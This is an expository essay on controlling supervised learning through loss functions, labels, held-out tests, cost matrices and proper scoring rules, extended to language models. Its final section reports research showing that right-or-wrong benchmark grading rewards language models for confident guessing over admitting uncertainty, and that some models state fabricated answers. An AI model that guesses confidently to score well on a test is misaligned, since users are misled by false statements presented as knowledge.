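# How classical supervised learning was controlled through objectives, data and constraints, and what carries over to pretrained models

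## How supervised learning worked and where its builders could intervene

Supervised learning methods build a predictor from past cases with known outcomes. A bank, for example, has files on borrowers who repaid and borrowers who did not. A computer searches for a rule that links the contents of a file to the outcome, and the bank applies the rule to new applicants. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, date nearly all the ingredients of supervised learning to the decade after the Perceptron, a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957 to sort small images into two classes.

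Before general-purpose pretrained models, which are first trained on very broad data (usually to predict text) and then used for many tasks, builders had fairly few ways to make a machine-learning system behave as they wanted. They could choose the loss function, the input features and the labels, and they could constrain the model. Each is a means of control, a choice by the builder that predictably changes what the trained model does.

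Credit scoring, one of the oldest uses of statistical classification, is a convenient example of these choices. *Statistical Classification Methods in Consumer Credit Scoring* (Hand and Henley, 1997) describes it as the use of formal statistical methods to sort applicants for credit into "good" and "bad" risks. Suppose a lender wants to predict which applicants for a personal loan will fail to repay.

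### The table and the label

The lender starts with a table of past borrowers, one row per loan. Each column is a feature, a named input variable such as income or age. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark of credit models, includes a table from LendingClub, an American peer-to-peer lending platform. The table has eight features, all available when the borrower applied, including income, the ratio of debt to income, the loan amount and the FICO score (a standard American credit score). *Default of Credit Card Clients* (2016), from UCI's public archive of datasets, describes 30,000 cardholders in Taiwan with 23 features, including sex, education, marital status and six months of repayment history.

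A model's builders have to decide which columns it trains on, and it is easy to include the wrong ones. Many public credit tables contain columns that lenders filled in after the loan had gone bad, such as the amount recovered from the borrower, according to *PaMIR* (Liashkov, Varshavskiy and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 19 public loan-default datasets from the company zypl.ai. A model that trains on such a column looks accurate, but no lender could reproduce that accuracy on the day of the application, when the column is still empty.

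Each row also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. For LendingClub loans, *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) uses the platform's two categories, "Fully Paid" and "Charged Off", which the lender can write as 0 and 1. The label in another table in the monotonicity benchmark instead marks people who fell at least 90 days behind on a payment within two years. Whichever definition of a bad borrower the lender picks, it learns the answers months or years after making the loan.

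### Candidate functions, loss and training

A model is a function $f$ that takes an applicant's features, $x$, and predicts the label, $y$, here by returning a probability of default. The lender chooses a family of functions, $\mathcal{F}$, beforehand and searches only within it. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) names logistic regression as the historically predominant family for this task. A logistic regression multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $z$, and converts the score into a probability with the formula $1/(1+e^{-z})$. An applicant with a score of −1.1 gets a probability of 0.25. In the same comparison, methods that combine many decision trees were consistently more accurate. Trees can let income matter for large loans and hardly at all for small ones, while a plain logistic regression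 gives income the same weight for every applicant.

To choose among the functions in the family, the lender needs a loss function, a formula that scores each prediction against its label. Training minimizes this loss. Logistic regression usually uses the logarithmic loss, which is $-\ln p$ if the borrower defaulted and $-\ln(1-p)$ if the borrower repaid, where $p$ is the predicted probability of default. For the applicant at 0.25, the loss is 0.29 after repayment and 1.39 after default. If the model had predicted 0.01 and the borrower had defaulted, the loss would have been 4.6.

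What the lender would like to make small is the risk, the expected loss over the whole population of applicants:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

It cannot compute this, because it has not seen the whole population. It has $n$ past loans. So it minimizes the average loss on those instead, a procedure that goes by the name of empirical risk minimization:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

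Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes the problem behind this formula using three components. A generator produces inputs from a fixed but unknown distribution. A "supervisor" returns an answer to each input according to a rule that is also fixed and unknown. A learning machine can implement a given set of functions, and learning means picking the one that best approximates the supervisor's answers. Least squares and maximum likelihood, two much older statistical methods, are special cases.

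The minimization itself is mostly arithmetic. In the version that Hardt and Recht call the workhorse of modern machine learning, the stochastic gradient method, the computer takes one past loan at random, checks the prediction and shifts the weights $w$ a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For logistic regression the shift has a simple form:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - p)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. If the applicant at 0.25 defaulted, $y - p$ is 0.75 and the weights move so that similar applicants get a higher probability next time. If the applicant repaid, $y - p$ is −0.25 and the weights move the other way, by a third as much. The computer repeats this many thousands of times.

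A builder can intervene here too, by adding a penalty on large weights to the loss so that the fitted function follows less of the noise in the data. The builder can also impose constraints, either by adding another term to the loss or by narrowing the family $\mathcal{F}$, for instance to functions whose predicted risk never rises with income.

A lender may care about the number of wrong predictions, but Hardt and Recht note that minimizing that number directly is NP-hard (computationally intractable in general), even for linear rules. Builders therefore train on a smoother loss and count the mistakes afterwards.

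### Why a held-out test supports a promise

A low average loss on the training loans is little evidence that a program will predict well for new applicants. A program that memorized the table would score perfectly on it but could only guess about a new applicant. The difference between the risk and the empirical risk is called the generalization gap, and its size cannot be determined from the training data alone.

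The remedy is to set some loans aside before training and use them only to check the finished model. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Suppose the lender holds out 10,000 loans, freezes the model, sets the probability above which a prediction counts as "default", and then tallies the errors. Each loan scores 1 if the prediction was wrong and 0 if it was right. The measured error rate is the average of these 10,000 independent scores, and its expected value is the true error rate.

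Hoeffding (1963), in *Probability Inequalities for Sums of Bounded Random Variables*, derived a limit on how often such an average strays far from its expected value. For $m$ test cases and any margin $t$, the two-sided form is

$$P\big(|\hat R - R| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2mt^2}$$

where $\hat R$ is the measured error rate and $R$ the true one. Setting the right-hand side to a tolerated failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives

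$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

With $m$ = 10,000 and $\delta$ = 0.05, the margin is 0.0136. If the lender measures an error rate of 18%, it can state with 95% confidence that the true rate lies between about 16.6% and 19.4%, provided that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases. Halving the margin takes four times as many test loans. The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* works through a common approximation that gives a margin of about one percentage point for 10,000 cases. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for every sample size and every true error rate.

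The formula does not depend on how the model works inside. It applies to a logistic regression with eight weights and to a neural network with millions, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states it in the same form for networks. It also covers bounded quantities other than errors, so researchers later used bounds of this type to check constraints before releasing a model.

A lender without a held-out set can measure errors on the training data and use Vapnik's bound, which holds for all functions in a family at once and therefore covers the one that training selects. The bound depends on the family's VC dimension, a measure of its flexibility, which for linear rules is the number of features plus one. For a linear rule with eight features and 10,000 training loans, the margin is about 9 percentage points, against 1.4 for the held-out test at the same confidence. More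 flexible families have much wider margins. Applying the simple Hoeffding margin to the training data would be a mistake because the same data were used to select the model, as Gorriz (2026) explains in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*.

The same problem returns when a lender consults its test set repeatedly. Testing 20 finished models on the same 10,000 loans is still manageable, because each margin only has to grow to about 1.8 points for all 20 to hold together with 95% confidence. But that calculation assumes that the lender built all 20 models before looking at any result. If it designs the next model in response to the last test score, the test cases have become part of training, and the guarantee no longer holds. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined how much this matters in practice, using more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle. Entrants checked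 their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Comparing results on the two sets revealed little evidence of substantial overfitting.

The proviso about the distribution is harder for a lender to meet. Its test loans are loans that it issued, and it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives a small example of what this can hide. Outcomes are known for a quarter of a population, and half of them are defaults. A rule that predicts default for everyone and a rule that predicts it for no one are each wrong in half of the known cases. If everyone else would have repaid, the first rule is wrong for 87.5% of the population and the second for 12.5%. If everyone else would have defaulted, the figures swap. Collecting more records through the same process, however many,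 would not show which is true. The example is extreme, since a real lender usually has some idea how refused applicants differ from accepted ones, but Hoeffding's margin does not narrow the range of possible error rates.

The other difficulty is that models are trained on past loans but used on later ones. The monotonicity benchmark trains on LendingClub loans from 2007 to 2015 and tests on loans from 2017 and 2018, which is closer to real use than a random split. Even a split by date can overstate a model's performance. Liashkov and colleagues observe that the training data include outcomes nobody would have known when the test period began, unless the gap between the two periods is as long as loans take to resolve.

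### The threshold and the decision

To turn a probability into a decision, the lender sets a decision threshold, the predicted probability above which it acts, in this case by refusing the loan. The applicant with a probability of 0.25 is refused at a threshold of 0.20 and approved at 0.30. The right threshold depends on what each kind of error costs, and a missed default usually costs a lender much more than a needless refusal. The lender can move the threshold without retraining the model. But if it tries many thresholds on the test loans and keeps the best one, it has reused its test set in the way just described, so careful builders keep a separate validation set for such choices.

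### Four conditions behind classical control

All of this relied on a single fixed task, named inputs, labels that someone chose, and use on a population like the one in the training data.

The loan model has a single task, estimating the chance of default on a personal loan, so one error rate can describe its performance and it makes sense to ask what a mistake costs. Its inputs are named columns, so a builder can delete the one for marital status or write a requirement that refers to the one for income. Its labels follow a definition that people at the lender chose and could have chosen differently. Next year's applicants resemble past borrowers closely enough for the test result to apply to them. Vapnik's formulation builds in this last condition by keeping the distribution of inputs and the supervisor's rule fixed.

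### How a general-purpose pretrained model is made

The making of a language model begins with much the same formula. Its builders gather an enormous body of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually follows. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the objective as

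$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. With the sign reversed, this is the logarithmic loss again, and the next token plays the part of the label.

A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow instructions, so its builders fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are instructions paired with good responses. Many builders also use preference tuning and reinforcement learning. In preference tuning, the data record which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

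The stages differ greatly in size. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with openly available weights that was pretrained on 7.1 trillion tokens, then trained on about 100 billion more chosen for science and reasoning. Training on longer texts, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning followed. Stages can also repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recounts how the builders of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, applied fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and repeated both steps, using the model's own best outputs as examples for the second round of fine-tuning.

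Such a model has no single fixed task. The same weights may summarize a contract in one conversation and debug a program in the next. It also has no named inputs. An applicant's income may appear somewhere in a paragraph, so there is no income column to delete or constrain. The condition on labels holds in part. People choose the responses in fine-tuning and the scoring in reinforcement learning, but in pretraining the target is the next token of a web page, which nobody chose as the right answer. The population is hard even to define. Hardt and Recht, writing about sampling in general, invite the reader to imagine drawing a random sample of spoken English sentences, and what users will type into a chatbot is no easier to define.

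Giving a language model one narrow job restores some of the missing conditions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* does this with about 396,000 LendingClub loans and 21 named predictors, so the task is fixed and the label is again repayment or charge-off. Hoeffding's bound can then apply to the model's error rate on held-out loans, as it would for any other classifier, provided that those loans, which have been public for years, were not in the model's training text.

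## The loss function and the costs of different errors

Many builders of classifiers hold an opinion such as "missing a case is worse than a false alarm". Before a model's decisions can follow from that opinion, someone has to put numbers on it. The usual form is a cost matrix, a table with one cost for each combination of decision and true answer. Suppose a clinic screens people for a disease. A needless follow-up test costs 1 unit, a missed illness costs 19, and correct decisions cost nothing:

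| | Person is healthy | Person is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Send home | 0 | 19 |
| Follow up | 1 | 0 |

### From costs to a threshold

Write $q$ for the true probability that a person is ill, $FP$ for the cost of a false alarm and $FN$ for the cost of a miss. Following up costs $(1-q)\,FP$ on average and sending the person home costs $q\,FN$. Following up is at least as cheap when

$$(1-q)\,FP \le q\,FN \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q \ge \frac{FP}{FP+FN}$$

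With costs of 1 and 19, the threshold is 1/20, or 0.05. For someone with an 8% chance of illness, going home has an expected cost of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52, and a follow-up has an expected cost of 0.92. The clinic should follow up, even though this person is probably healthy. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) treats it as the essence of the subject that the best action may be the one that suits the less probable answer. The derivation holds wherever the probability comes from, so researchers have also tried such thresholds on language models by stating the cost of a wrong answer in the prompt.

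Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so costs of 2 and 38 give the same threshold as costs of 1 and 19. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding a constant to a column of the cost matrix changes no decision. If correct decisions have costs or benefits of their own, the builder can therefore subtract each one from its column first.

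It is still easy to write a cost matrix that makes no economic sense. Elkan's example is the matrix supplied with a widely used dataset of German loan applicants, in which approving a bad borrower costs 5, refusing a good one costs 1, and correct decisions cost 0. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The 1 is a forgone profit, measured from a different baseline than the 5. A consistent matrix has 0 for both refusals, −1 for a good loan and 5 for a bad one. Both matrices give a refusal threshold of 1/6 on the probability of default, because they differ only by a constant in the column for good borrowers. But their totals differ, so a bank that used the faulty matrix to compare two groups of applicants could get the difference in profit wrong.

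Costs can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a card company gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent transaction and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a legitimate transaction earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses all of it. With these figures, the company should refuse a $10 purchase only if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but it should refuse a $1,000 purchase if the chance is above about 4%.

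### Building the costs into training

Many standard learning programs return a class and in effect use a threshold of 0.5. Elkan proved how to make such a program act at a different threshold by changing its training data. If the program's own threshold is $p_0$ and the builder wants $p^*$, the number of negative examples should be multiplied by

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For the clinic, $p_0$ is 0.5 and $p^*$ is 0.05, so the factor is 1/19. If its records cover 400 ill people and 19,000 healthy ones, the clinic keeps all 400 ill people and a random 1,000 of the healthy ones.

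Among people with a 5% chance of illness, there is one ill person for every 19 healthy ones. After the clinic drops 18 of every 19 healthy records, the ratio in that group is one to one, which is the point where the program switches from one answer to the other. This works only if the remaining healthy records are still typical of healthy people, which they would not be if the clinic mostly dropped the records of young people.

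Class weights do the same job without discarding anything. The clinic multiplies the loss on every ill person by 19, so that the logarithmic loss becomes $-19\ln p$ for the ill and $-\ln(1-p)$ for the healthy, where $p$ is the probability that the model reports. The report with the lowest expected loss is then no longer $q$ but

$$p = \frac{19q}{19q + (1-q)}$$

which equals 0.5 when $q$ is 0.05. Moving the threshold to 0.05, weighting the ill by 19 and keeping one healthy record in 19 therefore all lead to the same decisions, at least in the ideal case.

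Costs and class frequencies are therefore interchangeable. Ling and Sheng note that doubling the share of positive examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. Builders often balance their classes because they think learning programs handle rare ones badly, but they are also choosing a cost ratio, perhaps without noticing. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) analyzes credit-card data with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions. Balancing those classes and keeping the threshold at 0.5 amounts to treating a missed fraud as nearly 580 times as costly as a false alarm.

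### When the three methods agree

The equivalence is exact if the family of candidate functions contains the true probabilities and there are enough data to find them. *Maximum Likelihood in Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Dmochowski, Sajda and Parra, 2010) proves that, under those conditions, a builder can train once with the ordinary logarithmic loss and handle any cost ratio by moving the threshold.

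A linear rule usually cannot match the true boundary between the classes. Changing its threshold shifts its boundary without turning it, while retraining with new cost weights can also turn it. Dmochowski and colleagues constructed a two-feature example in which the best boundaries for extreme cost ratios are at right angles, so changing the threshold cannot produce one from the other. They also tested a linear rule on 1,000 German bank loans, where the profit or loss varied by loan. Thresholding earned an average of 3.0 marks per applicant and weighting earned 19.8. The standard errors were 18.1 and 14.7 marks, so the averages alone are weak evidence, though a paired sign test favored weighting. In their two smallest datasets, with a few hundred records each, weighting brought little benefit.

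With flexible models, however, training on a weighted loss can do worse on that same loss than ordinary training followed by a conversion of the probabilities. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods by training neural networks on chest X-rays, with pneumonia given 99 times the weight of any other class. They converted the probabilities with the several-class version of the formula above. The weighted loss was about 7% lower with ordinary training and conversion, on average over five runs. When they emphasized cats in a standard set of small images, the gap was 27%. The effect on decisions was smaller, and for two of the four chest conditions there was no average difference.

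They attribute the result to the shape of the loss. With a weight of 99, the best report for a patient whose true probability is 10% is 0.92. The best reports are close to 1 across most of the range of true probabilities, so the loss changes little there when the network gets better at telling patients apart. This may not be the whole explanation, because the weighted loss is more sensitive than the ordinary one at very low probabilities, and only 0.3% of the training images had a pneumonia label. The X-ray result need not contradict the German bank result, since a linear rule with five features is probably far from the true probabilities and a deep network can get much closer.

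In practice, undersampling throws data away, and duplicating rare examples or giving a few cases very large weights makes overfitting more likely. Elkan found that rebalancing has little effect on decision trees and Bayesian classifiers, and advised training on the data as they are and then applying the threshold to the estimated probabilities.

SMOTE, the most popular form of resampling, creates artificial examples of the rare class at random points on the line between a real example and one of its near neighbors. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, are skeptical of further variants. New versions beat the original in 79% of the comparisons that had a winner in their inventors' own papers, but independent studies found smaller gains when the alternative was a strong model with a tuned threshold. Intharah and colleagues also estimate that 37% of applications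 resample the whole dataset before splitting off the test set, which lets information about the test cases into training.

Musayev's comparison covers 45 tasks and four kinds of model. It measures F1, which combines the share of actual positives found with the share of positive predictions that were correct. SMOTE with a tuned threshold improved F1 by 0.076 on average, compared with 0.059 for tuning alone. All of SMOTE's advantage came from small neural networks, while tuning alone did better for logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees. Thirty of the tasks were synthetic, so the exact figures may not transfer. F1 also does not measure cost.

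F1 also ignores the quality of the probabilities, and rebalancing damages them by design. After training on the reduced records, the clinic's model reports 0.5 for a person whose real chance of illness is 5%. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage in random forests and boosted trees on five public datasets. Calibration error here is the average gap between the predicted probability and the share of positives that occurred, over ten bands of probability:

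| Training | Mean calibration error |
|---|---|
| Data as they are | 0.052 |
| Class weights | 0.058 |
| SMOTE | 0.061 |
| Duplicating rare examples | 0.064 |
| Undersampling | 0.186 |
| SMOTE, then recalibration | 0.021 |

The figure for undersampling depends heavily on one dataset with only 34 positive cases, where balancing left about 50 training examples. For medical models, *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) also argued that correcting for class imbalance harms logistic regression. *Tipping the Balance* (2026) cites later simulations with several learning algorithms, in which uncorrected models were always at least as well calibrated as corrected ones.

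When only the class ratio has changed, a builder can undo the distortion with another of Elkan's theorems, on base rates. For the clinic, the correction is $q = p/(p + 19(1-p))$, which turns a reported 0.8 back into 0.17. Liu found that this kind of correction does not work after SMOTE, because the artificial examples also change what a typical positive case looks like. The builder can instead refit the probabilities on held-out data, as in the last row of the table.

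### Why training does not count errors

The error count is intractable to minimize in general. It is also a step function of the model's weights, so a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged and doesn't show which direction would reduce it.

The smoother losses that builders minimize in its place are surrogates for the error count. Code the label as $y = +1$ or $-1$ and let the model return a score $f$ whose sign is its prediction. The product $m = yf$, called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right, and grows with the model's confidence. The common surrogates are functions of $m$:

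| Loss | Formula | Wrong, $m=-2$ | Barely right, $m=0.5$ | Clearly right, $m=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error count | 1 if $m \le 0$, else 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic | $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ | 2.13 | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| Hinge | $\max(0, 1-m)$ | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Exponential | $e^{-m}$ | 7.39 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The logistic loss is the logarithmic loss in another notation. Support vector machines use the hinge loss to find a boundary with a wide gap on either side, and AdaBoost uses the exponential loss to combine many weak rules. All three losses are convex (bowl-shaped), so for a linear model, a training procedure that keeps lowering the loss cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

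Whether a low surrogate loss also means few errors is a separate matter, and Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, settled it. For a case whose probability of being positive is $q$, the expected surrogate loss of a score $f$ is $q\,\phi(f) + (1-q)\,\phi(-f)$. They call a loss $\phi$ classification-calibrated if, for every $q$ other than 1/2, a score with the wrong sign always has a strictly higher expected loss than the best available score. They then prove that

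$$\psi\big(R(f)-R^*\big) \;\le\; R_\phi(f)-R_\phi^*$$

where $R$ is the error rate, $R_\phi$ is the expected surrogate loss, the stars mark the lowest values that any function could reach, and $\psi$ is a function that depends on the loss. If the loss is classification-calibrated, pushing the right-hand side to zero forces the error rate to its minimum as well. If it is not, no such guarantee is possible.

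For the exponential loss, $\psi(\theta) = 1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$. If a model's expected loss is within 0.02 of the minimum, its error rate is guaranteed to be within about 20 percentage points of the best possible. To guarantee 2 points, the expected loss must be within 0.0002 of the minimum. These are worst cases, and real models usually do better. The minimum is taken over all functions, so the bound is of little use when the model's family of functions cannot get near it.

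Classification calibration is much weaker than calibration of probabilities, because it ensures only that the best score falls on the right side of the threshold when $q$ is above or below 0.5. With the hinge loss, for example, the best score is +1 whenever $q$ is above one half and −1 whenever it is below. People with a 10% and a 40% chance of illness therefore get the same score, and the clinic cannot apply its threshold of 0.05. *Risk minimization, probability elicitation, and cost-sensitive SVMs* (Masnadi-Shirazi and Vasconcelos, 2010) describes two common repairs. Shifting the threshold is unreliable because the scores are not accurate probabilities. Penalizing misses more heavily has little effect when a boundary can separate the training classes perfectly, because no example then incurs a penalty and the boundary stays midway between the classes. The paper proposes a lopsided hinge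 loss whose best score changes sign at $q = FP/(FP+FN)$.

### Losses that are lowest at the true probability

A builder who wants to set the threshold later needs a loss that trains the model to output probabilities. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting the distribution the outcome is drawn from, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse expected score.

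The Brier score is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1. If the event has probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is zero only when $p = q$. For the logarithmic loss, the derivative of the expected value gives the answer:

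$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)\big] = \frac{p-q}{p(1-p)}$$

This is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the expected loss has a single minimum, again at $p = q$. Both rules are strictly proper. They differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. The Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1, while the logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability given to the actual outcome approaches zero. Forecasting competitions use both rules; according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one.

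An exercise in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) shows that the absolute difference $|y-p|$ is not proper, though it looks just as reasonable. Its expected value is $q + p(1-2q)$, a straight line in $p$, so the best report is 0 or 1 unless $q$ is one half. For a person with a 5% chance of illness, the honest report of 0.05 has an expected loss of 0.095, while a report of zero has an expected loss of 0.05. A clinic that trained on this loss would push its model toward reporting zero for everyone whose chance of illness is below one half.

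The same choice arises when the target is a quantity. Squared error is lowest, on average, at the mean of the possible outcomes, and absolute error at the median. Quantile loss generalizes the median. It charges $\tau$ for each unit by which the prediction $f$ is too low and $1-\tau$ for each unit by which it is too high:

$$\ell_\tau(f,y) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y \ge f\\ (1-\tau)(f-y) & \text{if } y < f\end{cases}$$

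Raising the prediction slightly lowers the loss by $\tau$ per unit when the outcome is above it and raises the loss by $1-\tau$ per unit when the outcome is below it. The expected loss is therefore lowest where the outcome has probability $\tau$ of falling below the prediction. If the clinic is ordering vaccine and a missing dose is 19 times as bad as a leftover one, it sets $\tau$ to 19/20, and the trained model estimates the 95th percentile of demand instead of the average.

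### Limits of control through the loss

A proper loss is lowest at the true probabilities, but a model with too few features, too rigid a form or too little data may not reach them. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, an example from the software library scikit-learn, uses the German applicants again, with their costs of 5 and 1. The formula gives a threshold of 1/6. (A comment in the code gives 1/5, the ratio of the costs.) A search by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets part of the training data aside, gave 0.02 for a boosted-tree model and reduced the cost on the test loans from 232, at the default threshold of 0.5, to 134. Such a low value suggests that the model's probabilities were too extreme, though chance may have contributed, since the dataset has only 1,000 applicants. Searching on the same loans used to train the model gave 0.28.

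As Ling and Sheng observe, this kind of tuning needs only a correct ranking of the cases, so it can improve decisions even when the model's probabilities are poor, provided there are enough positive cases to tune on. It can also help when calibration error is low, since calibration error was almost unrelated to how much tuning helped in Musayev's 45 tasks.

The costs are often guesses. If doctors can agree only that a missed case is between 10 and 40 times as bad as a false alarm, the probability threshold for flagging a patient lies somewhere between 0.024 and 0.091, and the model's output doesn't determine what to do with patients who fall within that range. Costs also change, for instance when a cheaper follow-up test arrives. A clinic whose model gives well-calibrated probabilities can change its threshold the same day, but one that weighted training errors by the old ratio has to convert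 the model's outputs or retrain.

A loss function controls only the quantity it scores. A model trained on recorded diagnoses estimates the chance of a recorded diagnosis. If doctors missed cases, this differs from the chance of illness because of the labels, not the loss. Two models with the same average loss can also differ in which patients they get wrong and in how their predictions change with a patient's age. A builder who cares about either has to control it by other means, starting with the choice of input features.

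## Error costs and confidence in language models

The clinic's model returns a probability, and the clinic compares it with a threshold of 0.05. A language model that answers a question in writing usually returns only the answer. It could have written "I don't know", but the user sees no number behind that choice. To make the choice reflect the cost of a wrong answer, a builder can state the cost in the prompt, extract a probability from the model and apply the threshold outside it, or put the cost into the reward during training.

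### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns $p$ points on average and declining earns zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is one reason models hallucinate, or state falsehoods with confidence. In the cost matrix for such a test, a wrong answer and a declined one have the same cost, so the probability threshold for answering is zero.

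Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give an admission of uncertainty no more credit than a wrong answer. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate responses on a scale, but it may still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains an invented fact. A model that always guesses therefore ranks above an equally knowledgeable one that admits uncertainty, and developers who tune their models to climb the rankings favor guessing. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

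Pretraining should make a model's probabilities roughly calibrated, because its logarithmic loss is a proper scoring rule. If scaling a group of those probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training would normally have made that change already. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

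A calibrated model can still produce false statements. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern that a model could learn. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample is a standard estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, so OpenAI's summary of their paper, *Why language models hallucinate*, says hallucinations are not inevitable. The paper's argument is about incentives, though, and it does not measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from how benchmarks grade them.

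### A penalty that sets the threshold

The proposed remedy is to choose a threshold $t$, deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, and state both in the prompt. A correct answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 gives 3, and a threshold of 0.9 gives 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer that has an 80% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (The preprint prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, a slip noted by Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*.)

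This is the same threshold formula as the clinic's. A wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, withholding a correct answer forgoes 1 point, and the first number divided by the sum of the two is $t$. In a later version of the proposal, declining earns $t$ points, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. Multiplying the earlier scores by $1-t$ and then adding $t$ gives these scores, so the best decisions are the same.

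Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench, to adopt this scoring, because they doubt that a few extra hallucination tests can outweigh the many tests that reward guessing. They also think the prompt has to state the threshold. If the penalty for wrong answers is hidden, which model scores best depends on the size of the penalty, with higher penalties favoring models that answer less often. If the prompt states the threshold, a single model could adapt to it and score best at every setting.

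### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Moon, an independent researcher, tested this on 12 models from four families with public training recipes and 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Each family had three checkpoints, saved after supervised fine-tuning, after preference tuning and at release. The models answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from obscure to famous.

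With a threshold of 0.75 in the prompt, all 12 models scored below zero, between −1.08 and −0.23, so each would have done better by declining everything. A negative score alone cannot tell a model that misjudges its own accuracy from one that disregards the threshold. Moon therefore varied the threshold and the wording separately on 500 of the questions. One version of the prompt added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The average share of questions that the models declined was as follows:

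| Prompt | No threshold | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

At a threshold of 0.75, the added line raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should increase abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it. Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At 0.75, two paraphrases of the rule led to 35% and 10% abstention, and a line that only allowed "I don't know", without mentioning a threshold, led to 55%.

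Moon estimated each answer's chance of being right from the models' own assessments and corrected these estimates using graded answers. The estimates cleared the 0.5 threshold on 46% of the questions, and 71% of the answers to those questions were right. The 91% rate could have been correct if the models had put nearly every answer below a 50% chance of being right. An evaluator who saw only that rate might wrongly conclude that the models were obeying a strict threshold.

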